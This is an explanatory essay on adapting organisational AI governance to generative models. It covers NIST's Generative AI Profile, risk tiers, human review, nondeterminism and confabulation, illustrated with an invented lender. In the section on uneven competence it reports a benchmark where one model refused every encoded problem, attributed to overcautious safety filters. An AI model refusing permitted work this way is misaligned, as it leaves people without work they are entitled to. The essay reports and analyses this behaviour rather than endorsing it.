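# How organisations adapt AI governance to generative AI: risk tiers, oversight and human review

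## What organisations govern when they govern an AI tool

AI governance within an organisation is the set of rules, roles and records that determine which AI tools people may use, for what work, and who is responsible for the results. Banks, hospitals, law firms and government departments all have some version of it, though most don't build AI themselves. They license a model from a supplier (the company that builds or sells it) and become its deployer (the organisation that uses it in its own work). A deployer usually governs a use case, meaning one defined job for which it uses the model, rather than the model alone. This includes governing the people, data and decisions around that job.

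Organisations developed most of these habits with single-purpose software, such as tools that score loan applications or flag suspicious payments. The habits fit generative AI less easily, because a generative model produces new text, images, code or other content in response to open-ended input. Staff who use a model to summarise meetings can start using it to write to customers without anyone buying anything new. Deployers therefore have to work out how much of their old routine still applies.

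### The ordinary cycle

The routine is easiest to see with an older kind of tool. In this invented example, a lender has for years used a statistical model that calculates a score from an applicant's income, debts and repayment history.

The lender keeps an inventory of every AI tool in use, with each tool's purpose and a named owner. The rest of its governance depends on this inventory, because nobody tests a tool they don't know about. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), an American advocacy group, made the same point in comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It called documentation a prerequisite for everything else, because it lets an organisation track its use cases, sort them by risk, apply safeguards and open the riskier ones to outside audit.

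Next the lender gives the tool a risk tier, which decides how strict the controls will be. A loan score goes near the top because it affects whether people get credit. The lender then writes an impact assessment, which examines whom the tool may affect and how. These could include applicants with short credit histories, or groups whom the score might treat worse than others. The tool also needs validation, which means independent testing of whether a system is fit for its stated use. Here, people who neither built nor bought the model run it on old loans whose outcomes the lender already knows and compare the scores with what happened. Someone with the authority to decide then uses the results to approve the tool, refuse it, or attach a condition, such as that a loan officer must look at every score close to the cut-off.

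That condition is an example of human review, a person's check of the model's output before or after it takes effect. Once the tool is running, change control requires staff to record, test and approve any change before it goes live, and to keep a way to restore the previous version. Monitoring means repeatedly measuring whether the score still predicts repayment, since changes in borrowers or the economy can make an unchanged model less accurate. Eventually the lender retires the model, which means switching it off, deciding which records to keep and checking that no other system still relies on it. The stages form a cycle because monitoring sends tools back to earlier ones. A score that has become less accurate needs new tests, and a score that somebody wants to use for setting credit limits needs a new tier and assessment.

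Four parties usually share this work. The business owner, here the head of lending, wants the tool, describes its purpose and answers for its daily use. An independent risk function challenges that description, carries out or commissions the testing, and can object. Its independence matters because the owner benefits from quick approval. Senior management sets how much risk the company will accept, decides the hardest cases and funds the controls. The auditor later checks only whether everyone did what the policy required and whether the records prove it, so a company that followed its own procedure can pass an audit with a poor model.

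Banks have divided work roughly this way for years, under supervisory guidance on model risk. Smaller firms often give two of the roles to one person, which weakens the check between them. The supplier has none of the four roles, although it holds many of the facts needed to carry them out. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports in *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* that participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents asked for clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners.

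### The claim that generative AI needs more

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a general guide for organisations that design or use AI. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. In July 2024 NIST added a companion for generative models, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. The profile covers twelve risks and suggests more than 200 actions, according to Miller's *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence* (2024).

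In Appendix A.1 of the Profile, NIST says that organisations typically understand the opportunities, risks and long-term performance of generative AI less well than those of non-generative tools, and that people may perceive and act on it in ways that "vary greatly". NIST therefore concludes that generative AI may call for different levels of oversight or different human-AI configurations, and may also warrant additional human review, tracking and documentation, and greater management oversight.

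Comparison with the loan score makes both reasons clearer. The lender can estimate how often the score is wrong because it has years of repaid and defaulted loans to count. It has no such record for generated letters, and the same question can produce different letters on different days. Two loan officers who see a score below the cut-off will mostly do the same thing, because the policy specifies what to do. If the same two officers see a fluent paragraph about an applicant, one may copy it into the file while the other ignores it.

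The appendix cites no study for either reason, and the support elsewhere in the Profile is uneven. For the first, NIST points to poor visibility into training data and the generally immature science of AI measurement. For the second, it links to research on how people treat automated advice, including a 2014 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues on why people abandon algorithms after seeing them err, which predates modern chatbots. The appendix grew out of consultation with a public working group, so the claim is best read as the considered judgement, in mid-2024, of people who work on the subject.

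Some of that judgement may become outdated. ChatGPT was about twenty months old when NIST published, which was too early to observe long-term performance. More time should help, though perhaps less than one would hope, because when a supplier replaces its model every few months, part of what the deployer has learned goes out of date.

A harder problem is that the reasons don't fully support the remedy. If people react to generated text in widely varying ways, as the second reason holds, then some of the reviewers an organisation appoints will react badly too. That is grounds for doubting that reviewers reliably catch errors, and extra review reduces risk only to the extent that they do. The argument supports "different oversight" fairly easily, but "more human review" needs a further premise about how well reviewers perform, which the appendix doesn't supply.

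### Two meanings of one phrase

NIST's vocabulary makes this difficulty a little harder to see, because NIST uses "human-AI configuration" for two things. In the appendix, the phrase means the arrangement of what the model does, what people do, and who has the final say. It has the same meaning in the framework's heading on oversight, which calls for policies that define roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations.

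But Human-AI Configuration is also the seventh of the Profile's twelve risks. NIST uses the term for the ways interactions between people and an AI system can go wrong. People may treat the system as if it were human, become emotionally entangled with it, avoid it without good reason (algorithm aversion), or accept its output without enough checking (automation bias).

The document can use both senses in a single line. Under one suggested action, organisations define acceptable-use policies for different human-AI configurations, meaning the arrangements, while the next column lists the risk addressed as "Human-AI Configuration", meaning the hazard. A committee that reports having "addressed human-AI configuration" could mean that it has assigned a reviewer or that it has checked whether the reviewer is paying attention, and only the second deals with automation bias. It is clearer to use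 the phrase only for the arrangement and to call the hazards by their own names.

### How much of the old cycle survives

The same appendix is more conservative than the claim suggests on its own. NIST says organisations can govern generative AI with the principles they use for any other technology, and may keep their existing risk tiers or revise them. It then lists 25 familiar tools and concerns that organisations can carry over, including impact assessments, auditing, change-management controls, monitoring and decommissioning. The Profile mostly adds things to examine within existing stages.

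| Stage | What NIST suggests adding for generative AI |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Record the underlying model, its version, the mode of access and who oversees it; define any exemption for AI embedded in other software |
| Risk tier | Weigh psychological effects on users and how far performance varies over time, among other factors |
| Impact assessment | Include downstream effects, such as those of third-party plug-ins |
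| Testing | Commission independent evaluations in proportion to the risk |
| Approval | Set minimum thresholds for a go or no-go decision |
| Human review | Use people to moderate content where models demonstrably perform poorly |
| Change control | Reassess after further training, after connecting the model to new documents, and for uses outside the initial tests |
| Monitoring | Watch in particular for confabulation, false content that a model presents with confidence |
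| Retirement | Plan for data retention, dependent systems and users' emotional attachment |

The inventory entry is a small addition, but it matters because a deployer that hasn't recorded which version it uses cannot tell later whether the supplier has changed it. The exemption for embedded AI spares a company from listing every office program that includes a writing assistant, but it also lets staff bring in generative tools without anyone assigning them a risk tier.

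Many of the actions NIST lists concern people who train models, and each organisation has to work out which ones apply to it. The list of risks is also incomplete. Miller quotes Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security programme at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, complaining that NIST ignored requests from several groups for a risk category on the labour market and the workplace. A deployer that uses the twelve risks as its checklist will have no heading for the tool's effects on the jobs of its own staff, including the staff it asks to do the reviewing.

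### A voluntary text under revision

NIST's framework and the Profile are both voluntary, and the key sentences of the appendix use "may". Lawyers have nonetheless advised clients to take them seriously. In *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that companies which adopt the Profile's practices may be able to rely on them as a defence against claims of negligence, bias or infringement. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a legal note on a later NIST draft about AI and cybersecurity, predicts that regulators and plaintiffs could come to use such a non-binding document as a yardstick. Both are forecasts, and Davis Wright Tremaine cites no ruling in which the defence worked.

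Tentative guidance also tends to become firmer when others restate it. Davis Wright Tremaine repeats NIST's "may warrant" in one passage, but in another describes the Profile as "clear guidance" that addresses the difficulty with additional human review and greater management oversight. A company policy based on the second passage would treat these measures as required, although NIST said only that they may be warranted.

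NIST has not yet replaced either text, as far as its own pages show. On its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST describes version 1.0 as under revision and still lists the July 2024 document as the generative AI profile. In April 2026 it also announced a concept note for a further profile, on critical infrastructure. According to a notice in the online edition, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the revision is partly a response to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

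That instruction mentions the framework but not the Profile. If NIST extends the edit to the Profile, it would most likely cut or change three of the twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts), but it could leave the argument of Appendix A.1 as it is. A deployer that copied NIST's risk list into its own policy should expect to check it again.

A newer NIST draft is stricter about human review than the earlier wording, "may warrant". The draft guide, released in August 2026, advises that qualified personnel should "always" review AI-generated content before an organisation uses it in decisions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*. The guide has a narrow subject, the use of AI to analyse an organisation's cybersecurity, and is open for comment until 15 October.

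### One model, three uses

The invented lender now licenses a single generative model from a supplier and puts it to three uses.

- Use A: the model writes notes of internal meetings.
- Use B: the model drafts replies to customers' questions about fees, 10,000 a month, and a member of staff approves each one before it goes out.
- Use C: the model runs as an agent, a generative system that can take actions as well as produce content, and issues refunds of up to $50 unaided.

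The old inventory had one line for one model with one purpose. This purchase needs one line for the model and one for each of its three uses because, as NIST notes, risk can exist in the model, in a particular use, or beyond any single organisation. If the supplier releases a version that handles numbers less well, all three uses may get worse on the same day, but with quite different consequences. A wrong figure in the meeting notes irritates a colleague, a wrong fee in a reply misleads a customer in the lender's name, and a wrong refund pays out money. The $50 limit applies to each refund and not to the total, so a thousand mistaken refunds could cost $50,000.

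The human-AI configurations also differ. In use A, people who attended the meeting can correct the notes from memory if they read them. In use B, staff formally have the final say, but whether they have it in practice depends on how carefully they read when there are hundreds of drafts a week. In use C, the model makes the final decision on every refund within the limit, so no employee checks for errors before they take effect.

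NIST's two reasons therefore carry different weight in the three uses. Variation in how staff treat the output matters most in use B, where the safeguard is a person. In use C, the lender's limited knowledge of the model's long-term behaviour matters more. Human behaviour still matters there, because customers also respond to the agent, and some will learn which complaints get them money.

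## Why the behaviour of generative models is harder to predict

NIST says organisations understand generative AI less well than older tools, for several largely unrelated reasons. A supplier could fix some of these problems by spending more on computing, but others would remain however capable the models became. The hypothetical lender's credit score and the model that drafts its customer letters illustrate the difference.

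### A score and a letter

The credit model takes the same few inputs for every applicant and returns one number, which doesn't change unless the inputs do. An analyst can raise an applicant's income by $1,000, hold everything else fixed and see how far the score moves. The lender's record of repaid and defaulted loans shows what happened rather than somebody's opinion of the score, though it has a gap because nobody learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

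For the letters, the input is whatever a customer typed, the lender's instructions and any documents the lender attaches. The output is a few hundred words. A letter can contain the wrong fee, or the right fee and a promise of a waiver that the lender doesn't offer. Often nothing later reveals the mistake, because a customer may simply pay the wrong amount. The lender therefore has to employ people to read and judge the letters, and two readers may disagree about whether an omission counts as an error.

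### Different answers to the same question

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate token, and the software then draws one at random, favouring the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours them. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which ought to make the output repeatable.

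Generative models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero, a setting that should in theory make their output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a large open model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, on Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

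The same prompt can produce different text because of the way computers do arithmetic. They keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A supplier's server handles many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which can depend on how busy the server is, affects the order in which it adds numbers. If two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates the rest of the text from that different token.

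Fixing the "seed", the starting value for the random draws, doesn't solve this, because a seed controls sampling but not the numerical causes, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. The number and version of the processors also matter, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models. These models write out long workings before they answer, so an early rounding difference can affect more of the text that follows.

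Engineers can remove the numerical variation, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS, which develops an open program for running models, reported an average slowdown of 34% in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability a "tractable engineering problem", but a lender that buys access to a model over the internet can't install the fix itself. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes differing answers at temperature zero as a problem for anyone who assumes repeatability.

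The 80 answers can differ without being wrong. Both versions of the birthplace are correct, for example, because Queens is in New York City. The lender needs to know how often a letter contains a wrong fee, and it can estimate that by running each test question 20 times and counting the wrong fees. Exact repeatability would help it reconstruct a disputed letter, but wouldn't help a customer if the model produced the same wrong fee every time.

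### Wording and context

A larger worry is that rephrasing a question may change the answer. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes early work by Sclar and colleagues, who found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. It also cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2, a model from 2023.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording came from the grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and found that rigid scoring methods often rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. If a grader accepts only "yes", a prompt that elicits "that is correct" appears to make the model worse. They conclude that modern models handle reworded prompts better than people had believed.

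Some sensitivity remains after that correction. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typing errors and irregular spacing lowered even the largest models' accuracy by several points, and GPT-5 in its minimal thinking mode fell furthest despite a high starting score. The two results are compatible because Hua and colleagues varied the template around a question, while the typing errors altered the question itself. This distinction matters to the lender because it writes the template once and can test it, but cannot control how customers spell. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites research in which even a polite phrase or an extra space changed models' predictions on classification tasks.

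A model that answers one prompt consistently may still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers gave models identical genetic data and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes. Some models returned nearly the same list every time they were given the same prompt, but a slightly different prompt produced a list with little overlap. Testing those models by repeating one prompt would not have revealed this problem.

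Context can also change the substance of a model's advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four commercial models six business scenarios, each with a correlation that didn't establish a cause. In one, report-writing had become 40% faster after a firm adopted AI, but the firm had changed its workflow at the same time. When the prompt asked for an academic examination of cause and effect, between 92% and 100% of each model's answers named a specific reason for doubt. When it asked for advice to present at a management meeting, the figures fell to between 7% and 18%. A one-line follow-up asking the model to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships raised the figures to between 73% and 100%.

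These results probably overstate the fall somewhat. The academic prompt mentioned causal relationships, so it partly asked for what Okumura was measuring. All six scenarios concerned the adoption of AI, and one of the four tested models also scored the answers, with a human check on only 50 of them. The models mostly kept their caveats in the scenario that asked how managers should judge the evidence rather than how to present a plan. Still, managers do ask for plans to present, and a lender that tested a model only with careful analytical questions would overestimate how cautious its answers to managers would be.

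### Confabulation

Wrong answers would do less harm if models signalled doubt more often. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why they frequently don't. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. The argument has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a true statement with the apparently easier job of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can serve as a sorter, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that

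error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − *a* − *b*

where *a* is the number of valid answers divided by the number of plausible wrong ones, and *b* measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. Both corrections are small in the cases of interest. A birthday, for instance, has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

A model can learn to tell correct spelling from incorrect because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a birthday that was missing from its training data. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data, because that share also indicates how many never appear there. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. A small lender's fees are more like birthdays than spelling,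 so a model that writes about them without the fee schedule is likely to invent plausible ones.

This bound applies to a model straight after pretraining. Suppliers then train it further, and could in principle train it to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose that tests state a penalty for wrong answers in advance. With a target of 90% confidence, a wrong answer would lose nine points. A model with 80% confidence would then lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 ×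 9 = −1) and would do better to abstain.

In May 2026, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The mathematics of scoring is hard to dispute, but the claim that public benchmarks explain why suppliers' models still confabulate is weaker, since suppliers don't have to train for a high place on a leaderboard. They can also reward abstention directly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

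Published rates of confabulation need careful reading. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, gave Claude 4.5 Haiku a rate of 28%. This means the model gave a wrong answer to 28% of the questions it didn't get right and abstained on the rest, not that 28% of all its answers were false. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times higher.

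A model can also have a low rate without being very useful. In a later Artificial Analysis table, MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declines to answer almost everything. High accuracy can mislead too. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 gave the most correct answers, at 57%, but ranked only third on Artificial Analysis's main index, which penalises wrong ones. Models also take the test without outside documents, so the results don't predict how often the lender's model will misquote a fee schedule it has been given.

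These errors are harmful because they look like everything else the model writes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes this partly to training on human preferences, in which raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a polished invention can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. A tired employee who invents a fee may also misspell the customer's name, and a supervisor who notices the spelling will check the figure more carefully. Generated text seldom gives that kind of warning. NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Finding out how often reviewers miss such errors requires experiments on people, because it can't be worked out from the mathematics of training.

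### Uneven competence

A generative model's success at one task is an unreliable guide to its performance on another, because tasks that look alike to a person can differ greatly for the model. People are used to making this inference about each other, for example by assuming that someone who can draft a loan agreement can also count the letters in a word.

Letter-counting is the standard example of this unpredictability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a capable model of its time, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". There is one, but in ten attempts the model always answered two or three. It processes text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and reliably counted one D. A layperson could not have predicted from the question that the first model would fail or that the second would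 succeed.

In *HalluScore* (2026), GPT-5 had the lowest error rates of any model tested on Arabic questions chosen to provoke mistakes, yet 25% of its answers contained factual falsehoods. Only 0.73% had faithfulness errors, meaning that they departed from the material in the prompt. Because the questions are deliberately hard, the 25% figure is no guide to ordinary use. But the difference between the two rates is a reason for the lender to put the fee schedule in the prompt rather than rely on what the model learned in training.

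Sometimes a model does worse than expected because of a safeguard rather than a lack of ability. On the reasoning problems of *Relay-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half what it had scored on an established exam, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well on both. One reason was that Opus refused every one of a group of encoded problems, which the researchers attributed to overcautious safety filters. The sample was small, at 90 responses, but a lender could have the same problem if letters about stolen cards, for example, resembled content the supplier had decided to block.

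Overall rankings don't show much of this variation. In Artificial Analysis's April 2026 results, the leading models in six subject areas came from three laboratories. The best general model may not be the best for questions about loans, and a model's success at meeting notes (use A) gives the lender little evidence of how good its letters will be.

### What only the supplier knows

NIST suggests that organisations document the sources, types, origins and possible biases of a model's training data. A deployer that licenses a closed model usually can't do this because the supplier hasn't published the information. A lender in this position doesn't know whether the data included its own fee schedule from three years ago, which the model might reproduce as current. It also can't tell whether the data included the questions in a public benchmark. If it did, a high score may partly reflect memorisation.

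Outsiders try to infer some of what suppliers don't disclose from how their models behave. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimated the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they could recall. It also found that models' tendency to answer wrongly instead of abstaining differed so much between suppliers that it could almost identify them, and that it could change within one supplier's range. Of the responses that weren't correct, at least 98% were wrong answers for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with 3% to 4% for the small versions of GPT-5. A deployer could detect this change by testing for it, but only OpenAI knows what caused it or whether it will last.

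Even information that a supplier has published may change. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reported for *Fortune* that OpenAI had changed several benchmark figures for GPT-6 Astra after announcing the model on 3 September. If the lender had copied the original figures into its approval file that afternoon, they would not have matched the supplier's page by the next evening.

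### Three kinds of ignorance

For a deployer, the useful distinction is between randomness it can measure, behaviour nobody has yet tested, and facts that only the supplier has.

Organisations can estimate how often a model's random variation causes errors by checking a sample of its outputs. Suppose the lender checks 300 randomly chosen letters and finds no wrong fee. By a standard rule of thumb, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than 3 divided by 300, or 1%. At 10,000 letters a month, there could still be up to 100 wrong fees. The lender can then decide whether 100 is acceptable or check a larger sample.

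That calculation covers only letters like those in the sample. If all 300 answered questions written in clear English, it doesn't cover replies to customers who mix languages or ask about a fee that the lender has abolished. Running the old questions more times won't show how the tool handles these cases. Somebody has to think of the new situation and test it, or restrict the tool so that the situation can't arise, for example by sending such messages to staff. The credit model has an advantage here because its inputs are few enough for an analyst to list.

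When only the supplier knows a fact, the lender has to ask for it, require it in the contract or use a different supplier. If the supplier won't answer, the lender can still record the question as open and limit what the tool may do. Testing can reveal the effects of a choice the supplier hasn't disclosed, but not whether the supplier plans to reverse it.

Extra human review, the remedy NIST mentions, indirectly addresses all of these problems. A reviewer may catch a wrong fee whatever produced it. But even if staff review every letter, the lender won't know its error rate unless somebody also records the corrections and checks what the reviewers missed.

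### How far the older tools were really different

There is a good case that this contrast with older models is exaggerated, because many older machine-learning models are opaque too. A modern credit model may combine hundreds of decision trees, and no one can read them and explain why an applicant scored 612. Lenders also buy scores from outside companies that keep their formulas secret. Repayment data arrives months or years late and may reflect an economy that has since changed. Banks have long dealt with these uncertainties by testing what a model does without fully understanding how it works.

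Generative models are also improving quickly. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) counted errors in conversations about stroke care. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 produced nine hallucinations, Gemini 2.5 Pro three and GPT-5 two. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 produced no hallucinations or critical mistakes. These counts come from one benchmark, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also tested in June, made a critical mistake without hallucinating. But the trend is clear, and the top accuracy on the Artificial Analysis recall test also rose from 57% in April 2026 to 67% in September.

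The strongest part of the case is that a deployer can restrict a general model to a narrow task. The lender could fix the prompt, have ordinary software look up the fee, and let the model only choose among 40 approved paragraphs. It could then test the system on thousands of past enquiries for which staff know the right paragraph. The result would be close to an ordinary classifier, with a measurable error rate. It would arguably be easier to check than the credit score, because the lender wouldn't have to wait a year to find out whether the output was right.

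This argument is correct for such a system, but the difficulty then lies in choosing the use case. The lender bought a generative model largely because it can handle questions for which nobody had written a paragraph. Each restriction makes the model's behaviour easier to predict but removes some of that benefit. Even with a fixed prompt, customers can still write anything, including typing errors. The degree of uncertainty therefore depends on how open the inputs and outputs are and on whether mistakes are discovered later, and the label "generative" is only a rough guide to either.

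### What better models change

Better models already make fewer mistakes on well-documented facts, and reasoning has fixed some well-known weaknesses, such as counting letters. Confabulation should keep falling where suppliers reward models for abstaining. More knowledge alone won't eliminate it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can always abstain.

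Progress isn't uniform, though. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models that write code refer to software packages that don't exist, an error attackers can exploit by publishing malicious code under the invented name. Across five models, with about 40,000 outputs from each, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names were false. The best result was almost the same as that of the best model from 2024, but the five included small and older models, so the strongest ones on sale may do better. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found several model families in which a later model recalled fewer facts than its predecessor, although some recovered in the next generation. Even when the average error rate falls, a model can still answer a question correctly in one phrasing and wrongly in another, which *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) calls factual instability.

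Several sources of uncertainty have little to do with how capable a model is. Repeatability depends on whether suppliers will accept slower computing, and disclosure of training data depends on what they are willing to publish. Customers would ask a better model equally varied questions, and there would still be no later event to show whether a letter it wrote was right or wrong.

Fluency may even become more of a problem as errors become rarer. If one letter in 100 contains a wrong fee, checking 300 letters will probably find some of the errors. If one in 1,000 does, the lender would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. At that rate, an employee who approves 100 letters a day could go two weeks without seeing an error to learn from.

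## Setting risk tiers for generative AI

If a lender must check 3,000 letters to be fairly sure of finding one wrong fee, it can't test every tool that thoroughly, so it has to decide which uses deserve the effort. Organisations usually do this with risk tiers. A policy defines a few levels, and staff assign each use case to one of them. The level determines who must approve the use, how much testing it needs and how closely people monitor it afterwards.

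### Computing a tier

Most schemes start with a questionnaire about the use. The business owner fills it in, and the independent risk function checks the answers. Suppose the lender scores four factors from 1 (least worrying) to 4 (most worrying) and adds up the scores.

| Use | Harm from a mistake | Difficulty of undoing it | Freedom to act without a person | Sensitivity of the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
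| Loan score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Use A, meeting notes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Use B, customer replies | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Use C, refunds | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The lender treats a total of 13 or more as critical, 10 to 12 as high, 7 to 9 as moderate and anything less as low. For a low-tier use, the owner signs a form and looks at it again in a year. A moderate-tier use needs the risk function's agreement and a test on past cases. A high-tier use needs independent testing and monthly error figures. Only senior management can approve a critical-tier use.

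These totals look more exact than they are. Adding the scores assumes that a 4 for freedom to act is as bad as a 4 for harm, which nobody has measured. If the lender also used the model to draft fire-evacuation instructions for its branches, with a manager approving them, that tool might score 4 for harm, 4 for difficulty of undoing the harm and 1 for each of the other factors. It would be the only one of the five tools that could get somebody killed, but its total of 10 would be two points below the refund agent's.

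One fix is an override that puts any use scoring 4 for harm in the top tier, whatever its total score. This moves the evacuation instructions there, but because a single answer can now determine the tier, owners have a strong reason to answer 3 instead of 4.

Many older risk methods multiply the severity of a mistake by its likelihood. The lender can estimate both for its loan score, but for a new generative tool it can often only guess at the likelihood. This may be one reason newer schemes put more weight on consequences and on how freely the tool can act.

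### Use, model or permissions

Risk-tier schemes differ most in what they rate. Some rate each use of a tool by the job it does and whom it could hurt. This suits deployers because harm depends heavily on the job. An error about a borrower's income is trivial in meeting notes but serious in a credit file. But rating by use requires a stable list of jobs, and staff can move a general model from one job to another in an afternoon. It can also miss failures that several uses share, such as those that appear after a supplier releases a new version of the model.

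A company can instead rate the model, for example by putting everything that runs on a large generative model into its high tier. This is quick, and it gives the company one place to record a supplier's changes, but it is a poor guide to harm. The lender's meeting notes and refunds would get the same controls because they run on the same model, while a crude script that paid refunds by fixed rules would not. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, similarly observes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

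Other schemes rate a tool's autonomy and permissions, meaning what it can do without a person and which systems it can reach. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, proposed something similar in a speech summarised in ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024). He used the history of electronic trading to describe three stages of adoption, in which a technology first supplies inputs to human decisions, then works beside people as a co-pilot, then acts as an agent. He wanted banks to put controls between the stages. Auditors can check permissions more easily than harm because permissions are software settings.

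Rating a model's risk by its permissions understates the risk from text that people act on. A model that can only write text can't make payments, but a manager may still reorganise a department on its advice. In Okumura's experiment, models left out most of their caveats about cause and effect when asked for something to present to management, and they needed no access to any system to do so.

The three methods work best together. Tiers based on use reflect the potential harm, limits on permissions stop the tool from acting outside its assigned tier, and a record of the model shows which uses depend on it.

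### The factors NIST lists

NIST deals with tiers in the part of the Generative AI Profile numbered GOVERN 1.3, which concerns matching the amount of risk management to an organisation's tolerance for risk. It suggests nine factors for organisations to consider when they define or update tiers for generative AI:

- abuse of information integrity, and effects on it;
- dependencies between the generative system and other IT or data systems;
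- harm to fundamental rights or public safety;
- obscene, offensive, discriminatory, invalid or untruthful output;
- psychological effects, such as algorithm aversion and emotional entanglement;
- the possibility of malicious use;
- significant new security vulnerabilities;
- greater effects on some groups than on others;
- unreliable decision-making, and performance that varies over time.

The list is strongest on hazards that rarely arise with credit scores, such as emotional entanglement. It is less useful for computing a tier, because NIST gives no scale or weights and does not name autonomy or reversibility, although several of the factors touch on them. A lender that scored only these nine factors might spend a long time on the chance of an offensive letter and very little on the refund agent's power to make payments. NIST published the list in July 2024, before agents were common in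 business, so a deployer that uses it now should add autonomy and reversibility.

NIST also suggests asking outside groups which uses are unacceptable, and planning how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. A risk-tier scheme therefore needs a way to refuse a use. Without one, any proposal in the top tier can get approved if its owner completes enough paperwork.

### Brussels, Washington and Singapore

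The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some practices outright, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. It classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI in products that already fall under safety law, such as medical devices. The second is AI for a list of uses that includes hiring, marking exams and judging whether individuals are creditworthy. A lighter class carries transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with a machine, and most remaining uses face few new duties.

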